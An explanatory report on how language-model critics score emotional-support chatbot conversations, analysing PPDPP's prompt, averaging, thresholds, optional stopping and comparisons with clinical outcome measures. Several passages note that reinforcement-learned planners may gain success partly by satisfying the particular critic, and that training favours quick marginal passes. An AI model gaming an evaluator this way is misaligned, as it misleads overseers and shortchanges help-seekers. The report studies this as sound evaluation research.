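# How reliably language models judge whether a counselling conversation solved the person's problem

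## What is a critic that decides whether a counselling conversation solved the problem?

In research on counselling and emotional-support chatbots, a critic is a language model that reads a conversation and judges how it turned out for the person seeking help. It picks one of a few fixed options, ranging from "feels worse" to "solved". Researchers use these verdicts to calculate a chatbot's success rate, which is the share of test conversations that end well within a fixed number of turns. Many also use the verdicts to train the chatbot, which then learns to produce the kind of conversation that the critic rates as successful.

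In this report, the help-seeker is the person with the problem, and the supporter is the human or chatbot trying to help. Most critic prompts use the terms "the Patient" and "the Therapist". Usually neither term fits, because the supporter is a chatbot and another language model plays the help-seeker.

### Language models as judges

A critic of this kind is an example of LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model). *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines this practice as using language models to evaluate objects, actions or decisions against predefined rules, criteria or preferences. A program puts the conversation and some instructions into a prompt, the model continues the text, and the program reads the continuation as a score, a label or a choice. The model usually draws its continuation at random from a probability distribution, so the same conversation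 can receive different verdicts on different runs.

The practice took off in 2023, when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, compared GPT-4's preferences between pairs of chatbot replies with people's preferences. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This result was attractive because human ratings are slow and expensive. But the study covered writing, coding, mathematics and general knowledge, and GPT-4 only had to choose the better of two replies. Comparing a pair is one of four forms of judge prompt that Gu and colleagues distinguish. The others are giving a score, answering yes or no, and choosing from several options, which they note is the rarest. A counselling critic must rate a single conversation on a scale, so evidence from paired comparisons applies to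 it only loosely.

### ESConv, and the trouble with reference answers

Emotional-support chatbots are usually tested on ESConv, a set of text chats between crowdworkers introduced in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021). One worker played the help-seeker and described a personal problem, which was current in three quarters of the chats. The other played the supporter, after completing a training course that only 425 of 5,449 applicants passed. Supporters labelled their messages with one of eight strategies, such as asking a question, reflecting feelings or making a suggestion. The paper describes 1,053 conversations, but the public release has 1,300. The standard split uses 1,040 for training, 130 for tuning and 130 for testing.

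These supporters were trained peers. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) points out that they were not professional counsellors and that ESConv does not consist of crisis conversations.

ESConv contains a human measure of outcome. Help-seekers rated the intensity of their emotion from 1 to 5 before and after the chat, and the average fell from 4.04 to 2.14. This drop somewhat overstates how much the supporters helped, because Liu and colleagues generally kept a conversation only if the rating had fallen by at least one point.

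Before critics came into use, researchers mostly tested a chatbot by showing it part of an ESConv conversation, asking for the next reply, and comparing that reply with what the human supporter had written. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE make this comparison by counting shared words and phrases. But a sympathetic question and a practical suggestion may both be good replies to someone who is afraid of losing a job, yet have no words in common. In the 2021 results, a model that chose a strategy before writing its reply scored slightly lower on BLEU than a model without strategies (5.35 against 5.45). People who chatted with both still preferred the model with strategies overall, by 51 conversations to 34 with the rest tied, though the preference was only weakly significant.

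A more serious problem is that this test never lets the chatbot hold a conversation. At every turn, it continues a chat that a human supporter has steered up to that point, so its mistakes cannot build up and no help-seeker reacts to what it writes. Comparing single replies therefore cannot show whether a whole conversation helped. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* and proposed the setup that much later work has copied.

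### Three models in one conversation

The arrangement, usually called PPDPP after the paper's method, has three parts. One language model plays the supporter, a second plays the help-seeker, and a third acts as the critic, which Deng and colleagues call the reward model. In their main experiments, all three were the same 2023 version of ChatGPT with different instructions.

Each test starts from one of the 130 ESConv cases and uses only its background, which consists of an emotion (such as fear), a problem type (such as job crisis) and a few sentences describing the situation. The help-seeker model opens with that description. The supporter model replies, the help-seeker model answers, and these two messages make one turn. Both models are instructed to write one short sentence at a time. After each turn, the critic reads the conversation so far.

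The critic judges a new conversation in which no person took part, so there is no human outcome to compare its verdict with unless someone labels the transcripts afterwards. It does not use the original human chat or the help-seeker's ratings of their own distress.

The critic's prompt gives the emotion, the problem type and the transcript, followed by the question "Has the Patient's issue been solved?" It allows four answers, listed from worst to best. The first three begin with "No" and add that the Patient feels worse, the same or better. The last is "Yes, the Patient's issue has been solved." The prompt doesn't define "solved" or include worked examples. It is also slightly inconsistent, because its opening instruction refers to the Patient's *emotional* issue while the closing question refers only to the issue. For someone about to lose a job, those could have different answers.

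One conversation that Deng and colleagues print shows what information the critic has to judge from. The help-seeker has just read an email about cutting costs and expects to lose their job. The supporter recognises how distressing this must be, and the help-seeker confirms feeling anxious and afraid about the future. The critic's first verdict evidently falls short of success, because the conversation continues. In the second turn, the supporter calls these feelings normal and mentions the help-seeker's strength and resilience. The help-seeker gives thanks for the reassurance, but this is still not enough for the critic to count the conversation as a success. In the third turn, the supporter promises that the two of them will look for ways to cope, and the help-seeker finds this comforting and is "ready to work on finding ways to cope". The conversation then counts as a success and stops,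 five turns before the limit of eight.

A human reader might well have chosen "feels better" here, because the job is no safer than it was and the coping strategies are still to come. The conversation could still pass because Deng and colleagues ask the critic ten times, convert the answers to numbers and average them, and a mixture of "feels better" and "solved" is enough.

They ran the same case with four other ways of guiding the supporter. Those conversations took between four and seven turns, and each ended with the help-seeker giving thanks or saying they were ready to begin. Nothing had happened to the job in any of them. Five conversations about one case are weak evidence, but they suggest that the critic's verdict may depend heavily on a polite last message from the simulated help-seeker. The conversations are also short. PPDPP's test conversations averaged 4.56 turns, even with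 every failure counted as the full eight, while the human chats in ESConv average 11.8.

### Stopping the conversation and rewarding the chatbot

The critic ends a conversation as a success when its verdict is good enough, and as a failure after eight turns without such a verdict. It also supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries actions, receives a number, the reward, for how well things went, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to high numbers.

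Training changes only a fourth, much smaller model, the planner that gives PPDPP its name, and leaves ChatGPT unchanged. Before each supporter message, the planner picks one of the eight ESConv strategies, and the program turns that pick into an instruction for the supporter model. The planner receives a small penalty, for example −0.1, for every turn that leaves the problem unsolved, and the critic's averaged score for the last turn. It thus learns to reach a passing verdict in few turns.

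After training, the planner can guide a supporter without the critic, but the critic is still used in testing to decide which conversations count as successes. With reinforcement learning, the success rate on ESConv rose from 73.08% (95 of 130 conversations) to 84.62% (110 of 130). Part of that gain could come from better support and part from skill at satisfying this particular critic, and the success rate alone cannot separate the two. Deng and colleagues also used three human annotators, who preferred PPDPP overall to each of three rival methods.

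### Later versions

Researchers still use the question in 2026, with different models and modified options. *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) uses the same four sentences, but letters them and adds instructions on when to choose each. Those instructions tell the critic to compare the help-seeker's state with the previous turn, a baseline that is not in the 2023 prompt.

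The success rates from these newer set-ups are hard to reconcile. In *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 as both the help-seeker and the critic. When GPT-5 was also the supporter, none of the 130 test conversations succeeded within ten turns. In Deng's version, the 2023 ChatGPT had succeeded in 100 of 130 without a planner. In *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that a trained model with only 0.6 billion parameters succeeded in every ESConv test conversation, after about two turns on average.

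These experiments used different help-seekers, critics and turn limits, and a success rate depends on all of them, so the results don't show that GPT-5 is worse at emotional support than a far smaller model. *Stop Training Against Soft Users* warns that simulated help-seekers who give in too easily inflate success rates. Its harder help-seekers lowered success rates in persuasion and bargaining. Oddly, on ESConv the same small model still succeeded every time with them, and in fewer turns.

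### Measuring agreement

Researchers evaluate a critic by comparing its verdicts with those of people, or with its own verdicts on a second run. The four options form an ordinal scale, meaning they are ordered but not necessarily equally spaced. For example, the step from "feels the same" to "feels better" may be much smaller than the step from "feels better" to "solved". This affects which of the five common measures of agreement makes sense.

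- Percent agreement is the share of conversations to which two raters give the same verdict.
- Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the agreement observed and p_e the agreement that two raters with the same habits would reach by luck.
- Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for any number of raters, and can treat the categories as ordered.
- Intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in numerical ratings that comes from differences between the conversations, as opposed to differences between raters and random error.
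- Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, shows how far two raters put the conversations in the same order.

The correction for chance matters a great deal when most conversations pass. Suppose a critic and a clinician each pass 90 of 100 conversations and give the same verdict on 86. Percent agreement is 86%, which looks good. But two raters who passed 90% of conversations at random would already agree on 82%, so kappa is only 0.22. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a gap of this kind for all 21 judges they tested on paired chatbot replies, where 85% agreement went with a kappa of about 0.48. (Some of that gap probably comes from ties, which their percentage leaves out.)

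Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally, so confusing "feels worse" with "solved" lowers the score no more than confusing two neighbouring options. Weighted kappa penalises larger disagreements more heavily, which suits an ordinal scale better. In *Beyond Reflection* (2026), a study of text-based counselling, two crowd workers' ratings of clients' distress levels had a weighted kappa of 0.677, and the language model Gemini reached 0.611 with one worker and 0.650 with the other. Rank correlation measures only whether two raters put the conversations in the same order, so a critic that rates every conversation exactly one step higher than the human rater gets a perfect score without ever giving the same rating.

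The choice of human raters also matters. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) reports intraclass correlations between model and human ratings that are conventionally labelled "good" (0.60 to 0.74) or "excellent" (0.75 and above). The human raters were trained psychology students, however, and the paper cautions against reading the figures as agreement with clinicians. A critic's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a case in which two small judge models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

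## How do the critic's answers become a score and a success rate?

In PPDPP, a conversation counts as a success if the average score of the critic's ten answers is high enough after any of the first eight turns. Small details of this procedure can change the success rate by tens of percentage points, even with the same critic and chatbot.

### Ten answers, one number

Deng and colleagues assign a score of −1 to "feels worse", −0.5 to "feels the same", 0.5 to "feels better" and 1 to "solved". The step from "the same" to "better" is worth a full point, twice as much as either of the other steps, though the wording of the four answers doesn't require this spacing.

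With ten answers, the mean works out as:

averaged score = (solved + 0.5 × better − 0.5 × same − worse) / 10

Here each word stands for the number of answers of that kind.

How much the ten answers vary depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how random the critic's word choice is. At 0, a model always picks the most likely next word. At 1, it samples words according to the probabilities it assigns them, and above 1, unlikely words get a somewhat better chance. Deng and colleagues set the temperature to 1.1 for the critic and to 0 for the models that play the supporter and the help-seeker. Without a planner, two runs of the same test case should therefore contain the same messages and differ only in where the critic ends the conversation.

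Averaging the critic's answers is meant to smooth out their randomness, and it seems to help. Ten answers matched human labels of the help-seeker's state better than one did, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 93.4 against 88.2. The benefit for training was much smaller. The planner succeeded in 84.62% of conversations when trained with rewards based on ten answers and 83.07% when trained with rewards based on one, a difference of two conversations out of 130.

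### Above 0.5, or at least 0.5?

The pass threshold is 0.5, which is also the score for "feels better". The paper is inconsistent about whether an average of exactly 0.5 passes. In the main text, a conversation succeeds if its score is "not less than" the threshold, but in the appendix, the score must be greater than the threshold. If all ten answers are "No, but the Patient feels better", the conversation succeeds under the main text's rule and fails under the appendix's.

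The strict version can't have applied to every task in the paper. Deng and colleagues also tested their method on price bargaining and teaching Italian, with a threshold of 1.0 for both. No conversation could exceed that threshold, because 1.0 is the highest possible average, yet they report success rates of 61% and 84%. Either version would work for emotional support.

The paper also has two smaller errors. In the main text, a conversation that fails after eight turns receives its averaged score as the reward, but in the appendix every score that misses the threshold receives a small penalty, for example −0.1. A conversation that ends at exactly 0.5 could therefore earn either 0.5 or −0.1. The appendix also contains a worked example that should have five answers but lists only four (three "feels better" and one "solved"). Its average of 0.7 is calculated from five numbers, so the missing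 answer is evidently a second "solved". This omission doesn't affect the outcome, because the four listed answers would average 0.625 and also pass.

### The rule behind the average

The strict version amounts to a simple rule about counts. An average above 0.5 means that the ten scores add up to more than 5, so it helps to look at how far each answer lies above or below 0.5. "Solved" is 0.5 above, "feels better" is exactly level, "feels the same" is 1 below, and "feels worse" is 1.5 below. The conversation passes if these differences add up to more than zero. Doubling everything gives:

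solved > 2 × same + 3 × worse

The lenient version also allows the two sides to be equal. We derived this rule, the table and the probabilities below from the published scores and threshold, and they do not come from Deng and colleagues.

The verdict depends only on the answers other than "feels better", and there may be very few of those among the ten. For example, nine answers of "feels better" and one of "solved" average 0.55, which is a pass.

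| Ten answers | Averaged score | Above 0.5 | At least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 better | 0.50 | fail | pass |
| 9 better, 1 solved | 0.55 | pass | pass |
| 7 better, 2 solved, 1 same | 0.50 | fail | pass |
| 6 better, 3 solved, 1 same | 0.55 | pass | pass |
| 1 better, 6 solved, 3 same | 0.50 | fail | pass |
| 7 solved, 3 worse | 0.40 | fail | fail |

Strangely, a conversation can pass when the critic calls it solved in only one of ten answers, and another can fail when the critic calls it solved in seven. One could defend the failure because the other three answers are "feels worse", which is a serious warning. The pass is harder to defend if "success" means that the problem has been solved, since a majority vote over the same ten answers would return "feels better".

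Whether a conversation passes also depends on the randomness in the critic's answers. Suppose that for some conversation the critic answers "solved" 5% of the time and "feels better" otherwise. At temperature 0, it would answer "feels better" every time, so the average would be 0.5 and the conversation would never pass under the strict version. With random draws, the conversation would pass 5% of the time if the critic answered once. With ten answers, it would pass whenever at least one was "solved", which has a probability of 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. With fifty answers, the probability would be 92%.

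Asking this critic more often brings the measured average closer to its long-run value, which for such a conversation is 0.525, slightly above the threshold. More answers therefore don't make the critic stricter. If the average were measured exactly, the conversation would pass every time, even though 95% of the critic's answers are that the problem has not been solved.

### Eight chances to pass

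Because the program stops at the first pass, a conversation has up to eight chances, and one is enough.

If the probabilities in the example stay the same throughout, the conversation fails all eight checks only when none of the 80 answers is "solved". The probability of that is 0.95^80, or 1.7%, so the conversation passes about 98% of the time. If the program checked only once, after the eighth turn, the conversation would pass 40% of the time, even though the help-seeker would be just as well off.

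Repeated checks also make a conversation more likely to pass when its long-run average is below the threshold and it should fail. Suppose the critic answers "solved" 5% of the time, "feels the same" 5% of the time and "feels better" the other 90%. The long-run average is then 0.475, which is below the threshold, but the conversation has a 25% chance of passing a single check and about a 90% chance of passing at least one of eight.

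Statisticians call this problem optional stopping. Someone who repeats a noisy measurement until it gives a favourable result will find favourable results too often. The final score is also too high on average, because the program stops when the score is high. In the second example, if someone asked the critic the same question about the finished conversation ten more times, the conversation would pass only 25% of the time.

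In real conversations, the chance of passing a check changes from turn to turn. In the first turns, the help-seeker is often still explaining what is wrong, so "feels the same" or "feels worse" are likely answers. Later, the help-seeker tends to thank the supporter and agree to try something. PPDPP's results fit this pattern. A constant pass rate of about 21% per check would produce its success rate of 84.62%, but conversations would last 4.1 turns on average, counting failures as eight turns. The actual average was 4.56, so the passes came somewhat later than a constant rate implies.

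The inflation can also be much smaller if the probabilities differ between conversations. Suppose the critic never answers "solved" for half of the conversations and does so 10% of the time for the other half, with "feels better" as the only other answer. The overall share of "solved" is still 5%, but the success rate after eight checks is 50%, because nearly all the conversations in the second group pass and none in the first do. The 98% therefore illustrates what the stopping rule can do, but doesn't show how much of PPDPP's 84.62% is due to it. Working that out would require the critic's answers for every turn.

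Success rates with different turn limits are not comparable either, because each extra turn gives the conversation another chance to pass the critic's check. If the chance of passing were 21% at every check, raising the limit from eight turns to ten would lift the success rate from about 85% to 90% without any change to the chatbot.

The stopping rule also affects training. Each earlier turn carries a penalty of about 0.1, so a conversation that barely passes in the third turn, with a score of 0.55, gives the planner a total reward of 0.35. A conversation that ends in the eighth turn with ten answers of "solved" gives it 0.30. Training therefore slightly favours a quick, marginal pass over a slow conversation that ends with every answer being "solved".

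### What happens when the threshold moves

Yang, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Emotional Support Conversations in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of the threshold directly. They used GPT-4o as the critic and kept the ten answers, the temperature of 1.1 and the limit of eight turns. Their critic chose from seven options, scored −1, −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. "Moderately better" scores exactly the threshold of 0.5, as "feels better" does in PPDPP, and only "significantly better" scores higher.

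In the paper's main experiments, a conversation had to score above 0.5 to count as a success. On ESConv, the best model succeeded in 41.5% of conversations, against 16.9% for the same underlying model with a plain prompt. Changing the criterion to "at least 0.5" markedly raised the success rates of the paper's method and the rival methods, but left their ranking roughly the same. The paper concluded that a substantial number of conversations score exactly 0.5, and kept the stricter criterion so that success would mean a clearer improvement.

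The simplest explanation for so many scores of exactly 0.5 is that GPT-4o often answered "moderately better" all ten times, even at a temperature of 1.1. Different answers can also average to 0.5. Averaging does little when the answers are all the same, and the success rate then depends mostly on whether the researchers count 0.5 as a pass.

Some conversations also pass narrowly. In one that Yang and colleagues print, the help-seeker's sister is in hospital after a serious accident. The help-seeker ends by thanking the supporter and promising to "take it one step at a time". The conversation scores 0.55 and counts as a success. Nine answers of "moderately better" and one of "significantly better" would produce this score, as would other combinations.

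By contrast, a conversation printed by Zhu and colleagues counts as a failure after ten turns. DeepSeek-R1 was the supporter and GPT-5 was the critic. The help-seeker is anxious because two close friends are arguing over a piece of gossip, and wants to help both without taking sides. The averaged scores for the first three turns are −0.125, −0.375 and −0.375. In the fourth turn, the help-seeker accepts a script for talking to the friends, and the score rises to 0.5. It stays at exactly 0.5 through the tenth turn, while the help-seeker reports feeling calmer and then speaks to both friends, who agree to a direct call.

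The same conversation would have counted as a success in the fourth turn if the criterion had been "at least 0.5". GPT-5 had a success rate of zero as a supporter, as did DeepSeek-R1 and the large model Qwen3-235B, but in at least one of these failures the critic judged that the help-seeker felt better. If many other conversations were also stuck at 0.5, the more lenient criterion would turn a success rate of zero into a high one. One printed conversation isn't enough to tell how common this was.

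The first three scores in that conversation are puzzling. Zhu and colleagues describe averaging ten answers, but the mean of ten answers under PPDPP's option scores is always a multiple of 0.05, and −0.125 is not. Averaging four or eight answers could explain the scores, as could different option scores. So the calculation seems to differ from PPDPP's, even though the four options are almost the same.

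Optional stopping inflates the success rate when a critic is inconsistent, but the seven identical scores also suggest that it was not much of a problem here. If GPT-5 had answered "solved" 5% of the time, the probability of getting 70 answers without a "solved" would be only 3%. With four answers per turn, it would be 24%. When a critic keeps giving the same answer, extra checks add little, and the treatment of ties matters more.

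Researchers also disagree about what the established criterion is. In *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, Liu and colleagues count "somewhat better" as a success on ESConv and call this the existing convention. Yang and colleagues also follow Deng's evaluation, but require more than "moderately better". The main text of the PPDPP paper provides some basis for the first choice, and its appendix provides some for the second.

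Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their near-perfect success rates on ESConv reflect the lenient convention and caution against reading much into them. They also tested their method on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations about emotional situations, and counted only "resolved" as a success. Their larger model (4 billion parameters) had a success rate of 9.2% there with the easier simulated users, compared with 99.0% on ESConv. The conversations also differ between the two datasets, so the stricter criterion may not explain the whole gap.

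A lenient criterion can also obscure how much better one chatbot is than another, even when their ranking stays the same, because nearly every conversation passes. Liu and colleagues compared their full method with a version that planned its replies but was not trained against a resisting user. On ESConv, the two succeeded in 99.0% and 96.9% of conversations, so they look almost equally good. On EmpatheticDialogues, the full method succeeded more than twice as often, in 9.2% of conversations compared with 4.2%.

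### Reporting the answers themselves

One improvement is to publish the averaged scores along with the success rate. *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* includes two for ESConv, a score for the help-seeker's final emotional state and an average over all turns. The final score was 0.504 for a plain prompt, 0.551 for the paper's own method, and 0.493 and 0.528 for two rival methods. The averages over all turns were much lower, between 0.245 and 0.317. If these scores use the critic's scale from −1 to 1, all four methods ended very close to the usual threshold, where a small difference in score can mean a large difference in success rate.

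An average can still hide disagreement among the critic's answers. Ten answers of "feels better" have a mean of 0.5, and so do six of "solved", three of "feels the same" and one of "feels better". The first set consistently indicates partial improvement, but the second is split mainly between the problem being solved and nothing having changed, so a human reader should probably look at the conversation.

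Researchers could avoid this by publishing how many of the ten answers matched each option at every turn. Readers could then apply a different threshold or different option scores without rerunning the experiment, unless the new criterion would have let a conversation continue past the point where it stopped. They could also see how often most of the answers were "solved", which is closer to what "success rate" suggests.

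The counts would not remove the effect of optional stopping, because the program would still have ended each conversation at a favourable moment. Ten fresh answers about each finished conversation would show how many of the passes hold up. Letting every conversation run for the full eight turns would show this too, as well as whether the help-seeker still felt better a few messages later. Either set of results would fit in a small spreadsheet, since 130 test cases with eight turns each give at most 1,040 checks, with four counts per check.

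## Do the options measure one thing, and what would "solved" mean to a clinician?

Three of the four options in the PPDPP prompt describe a change in how the help-seeker feels, and the fourth describes the state of their problem. Feelings and problems often improve together, but a short chat can calm someone who is about to lose a job without doing much to save the job.

### Feelings and problems

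Deng and colleagues instruct the supporter model both to reduce the help-seeker's distress and to help them "understand and work through the challenges". When they discuss earlier research, they give a drop in emotional intensity as an example of what counselling achieves, but their own example of a completed goal is "solving the seeker's emotional problem".

The four options don't overlap if read literally. The first three begin with "No", so they apply only while the issue is unsolved, and "solved" covers everything else. But the prompt leaves open whether the issue is the problem or the distress, and the interpretation can change the score a great deal.

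| After the conversation | If the issue is the problem | If the issue is the distress |
|---|---|---|
| A bereaved person feels calmer | feels better (0.5) | feels better (0.5) or solved (1) |
| Someone who had put off seeing a doctor has booked an appointment and is more frightened | feels worse (−1) | feels worse (−1) |
| Two brothers have settled a dispute over money, but one is still just as hurt | solved (1) | feels the same (−0.5) |
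| Someone may still lose their job but is no longer afraid | feels better (0.5) | solved (1) |

If the bereaved person's issue is the death, no supporter can solve it. The most favourable accurate answer is "feels better", and ten such answers fail the strict version of the threshold. A chatbot's success rate would then depend partly on how many such losses the test cases include.

The person with the doctor's appointment gets the lowest score on either reading, although booking it may be the conversation's best possible outcome. The scale has no option for progress on an unsolved problem. A chatbot trained on such scores could learn to reassure people about worries they ought to act on.

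For the brothers, the two readings are 1.5 points apart on a scale that spans only 2 points. If a critic's ten answers were split between them, at least seven would have to be "solved" for the conversation to pass. An even split would average 0.25, which looks like a slight improvement in feeling, though none of the ten answers reported one.

Deng and colleagues' critic for Italian lessons has an easier task. Its options are that the student translated the sentence wrongly, didn't try, translated part of it or translated all of it. It's debatable whether a wrong attempt is worse than no attempt, but every option concerns the same sentence, and the critic can check the student's translation because it is in the transcript. A counselling transcript contains only what the help-seeker writes about their feelings and their problem, and the counselling critic has no option for "can't tell".

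### What the numbers assume

When researchers score the options and average the scores, they assume that the gaps between scores are meaningful. In PPDPP, no option scores zero. "Feels the same" has a negative score equal in size to the positive score for "feels better", so a chat that changes nothing counts as a bad result. This is a value judgement that the wording of the options doesn't imply, though it is reasonable for a service that takes up people's time.

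The choice of scores can change which of two chatbots looks better. If chatbot A solves the issue for half of its help-seekers and leaves the other half feeling the same, while B makes everyone feel better but solves no one's issue, PPDPP's scores give A an average of 0.25 and B an average of 0.5. If "feels the same" scored 0 and "feels better" scored 0.25, the options would stay in the same order, but A would average 0.5 and B 0.25. Someone has to decide how much partial relief for everyone is worth compared with a full solution for some, because the model can't infer that from the transcript.

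The order of the options is doubtful when a help-seeker's problem is solved but they feel worse. They belong at the top of the scale if the issue being rated is the problem, and at the bottom if it is their distress.

### How clinicians record an outcome

The clinical measure most similar to the critic's question is the Clinical Global Impressions scale (CGI), which psychiatrists use in most drug trials. *The Clinical Global Impressions Scale* (Busner and Targum, 2007) describes it as two ratings. For severity, the clinician rates how ill the patient is now, from 1 (normal) to 7 (among the most extremely ill). For improvement, the clinician compares the patient's condition with the week before treatment began and picks one of seven answers: very much improved, much improved, minimally improved, no change, minimally worse, much worse or very much worse.

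The CGI rates a patient's present state separately from the change since treatment began, whereas the critic's single answer has to cover both. The CGI also has a fixed baseline, while the 2023 critic prompt has no baseline at all. *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* uses the previous turn as the baseline, so a help-seeker who cheers up in the third turn and stays cheerful in the fourth is, oddly, rated as "feels the same" in the fourth.

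None of the seven CGI answers is "solved" or "cured". In Busner and Targum's guidelines, even "very much improved" means the patient is nearly all better, functions well and has minimal symptoms. Busner and Targum illustrate "much improved" with an anxious patient who has taken medication for four months. The patient now sleeps seven to eight hours a night instead of four to five, worries for less than an hour a day instead of three or four, and can drive over a bridge again, though not comfortably. A month later, the same patient is afraid to leave the house alone and has thought of suicide, and they suggest a rating of "very much worse".

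To choose a rating, the clinician interviews the patient about the past seven days and also draws on case notes, relatives and other staff. Busner and Targum want the clinician to consider symptoms, how often they occur, and their effect on work, home and relationships, but the answers are still loosely defined. Dunlop, Gray and Rapaport (2017), in *Transdiagnostic Clinical Global Impression Scoring for Routine Clinical Settings*, criticise the CGI for this, and Busner and Targum acknowledge that there are no universally accepted rules for scoring it. Clinicians, like language-model critics, therefore choose between vague options, and their ratings are sometimes averaged too. *The α2-Subunit Preferring GABA Positive Allosteric Modulator, N-Desmethyl-Clobazam in Peripheral Neuropathic Pain Patients*, a drug trial, took the mean of its CGI scores. It also gave patients the same seven answers,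 but asked them to rate how they felt, whereas the investigator rated the patient's "condition".

### Recovered, improved, unchanged or deteriorated

Psychotherapy researchers more often use a questionnaire that the client fills in before and after treatment. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, proposed a way to turn the two scores into outcome categories. They interpreted the expectation that therapy should "do away with the problem that clients bring into therapy" as a return to normal functioning. They count a client as recovered if the change is too large to be measurement error and the final score is more typical of healthy people than of people in treatment.

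The first condition uses the reliable change index, RC:

SE = SD × √(1 − reliability)

S_diff = √(2 × SE²)

RC = (score after − score before) / S_diff

SD is the standard deviation, or how much scores vary between people. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely repeated measurements agree when nothing has changed. SE is the typical error in a single score, and S_diff is the typical error in the difference between two scores. If nothing had really changed, an RC above 1.96 or below -1.96 would occur less than 5% of the time.

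In Jacobson and Truax's example, higher scores are better, the standard deviation is 7.5 and the reliability is 0.80, so SE is 3.35 and S_diff is 4.74. A client who goes from 32.5 to 47.5 has an RC of 15 / 4.74 = 3.16, so the improvement is reliable. But the client is still below 50, the midpoint between the averages for people in treatment (40) and healthy people (60), so the outcome is "improved but not recovered". A client who went from 32.5 to 40 would have an RC of 1.58 and count as unchanged. A reliable change for the worse would count as deterioration.

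These categories also depend on the choice of cutoff and questionnaire. Jacobson and Truax discuss two other cutoffs, which would be 45 and 55 in this example, and the same client would count as recovered under the lower one. When they applied their method to couples in marital therapy, 33% recovered according to one questionnaire and 42% according to another, although both measured satisfaction with the marriage. The calculation also showed that 14 of 30 couples finished so close to the cutoff on the first questionnaire that measurement error could have put them on either side, a kind of uncertainty that the critic's verdict doesn't show.

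The same method works for questionnaires that clients complete at every session. One of the best known is the Outcome Questionnaire-45 (OQ-45), developed by Lambert, who is a partner in the company that sells it. His *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* (2015) describes 45 questions about the past week, covering distress, relationships, and functioning at work and at home. Clients answer them before a session in about five minutes. Scores run from 0 to 180, and higher scores mean more trouble. A change of 14 points or more is reliable, and a score of 63 or below is in the normal range. A client who drops from 80 to 60 has recovered, while one who drops from 90 to 70 has improved but is still above the normal range. A drop from 68 to 60 brings a client into the normal range but is too small to be reliable.

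| Measure | Who answers | What it covers | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPDPP critic | a language model that reads the transcript | feelings or the issue, in the conversation so far | not specified |
| ESConv rating | the help-seeker | how intense their emotion is at that moment | their rating before the chat |
| CGI improvement | a clinician | overall condition over the past seven days | the week before treatment |
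| OQ-45 | the client | symptoms, relationships and daily functioning over the past week | their first score and the normal range |

By these standards, most of what a critic calls success would be "improved" at best, and a clinician would want to wait at least a week before deciding. Recovery is also much less common than the success rates might suggest. In a Dutch study of 5,900 outpatients (de Beurs, Carlier and van Hemert, 2019, *Approaches to denote treatment outcome*), 19.6% had recovered at the first reassessment, about six months into treatment, and another 29.3% had reliably improved. Most of these patients had anxiety or mood disorders, so one would expect them to progress more slowly than ESConv's help-seekers, who brought personal problems such as a job crisis. But a chatbot that "succeeds" with 84.62% of help-seekers after a handful of one-sentence messages is clearly not achieving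 success in the clinician's sense.

### Who can tell whether someone is better?

A clinician's view is not a perfect standard either, especially when someone is getting worse. *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk for treatment failure* (Hannan et al., 2005) compared therapists' predictions with a statistical method based on the OQ-45. Lambert, who took part in the research, reports that for three weeks 40 therapists, half of them trainees, said after each session whether they expected the client to end treatment worse off than at the start. They knew that this was a contest and that about 8% of clients would probably deteriorate, but they couldn't see the clients' scores. Of 550 clients, 40 deteriorated. The therapists predicted deterioration for three clients, and only one of those predictions, made by a trainee, was correct.

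The therapists were still right about 509 of the 550 clients (92.5%), because most clients don't deteriorate. Predicting that nobody would get worse would have been right for 510. The kappa between prediction and outcome, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.04.

The statistical method identified 36 of the 40 clients (90%), by Lambert's count. The abstract of the 2005 paper gives 85% by the third session and 100% by the end of treatment, so the 90% may refer to a point in between. Neither account gives the number of false alarms, so it is hard to judge how good the method was. The comparison also favoured the questionnaire, because the OQ-45 supplied both the data for the predictions and the definition of deterioration.

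The critic's task is closer to noticing how someone is now than to predicting how treatment will end, which is harder. For *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010) read therapists' notes from 70 sessions at a university counselling centre. Before each session, the client had scored at least 14 points worse on the OQ-45 than at intake. Only 15 notes (21%) recorded any deterioration, and two recorded an improvement. Even when the score had worsened by at least 30 points since the previous session, only 13 of 41 notes (32%) mentioned it. Some therapists may have noticed the deterioration and not written it down, but that would have to be very common to explain figures this low.

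Therapists have reason to think well of their own work, so an independent rater might do better. In a study by De Beurs and colleagues, trained research nurses and psychologists rated patients on the CGI without seeing their questionnaires. By the first reassessment, 489 patients had become reliably worse according to their own answers. The raters judged 44 of them (9%) to be much or very much worse, and 38 to be much or very much improved. The rest fell into a middle group that includes "minimally worse", so the raters may have noticed some decline in many of them. The raters were also cautious about recording improvement, placing 47% of the 2,888 patients who had reliably improved by their own account in the same middle group.

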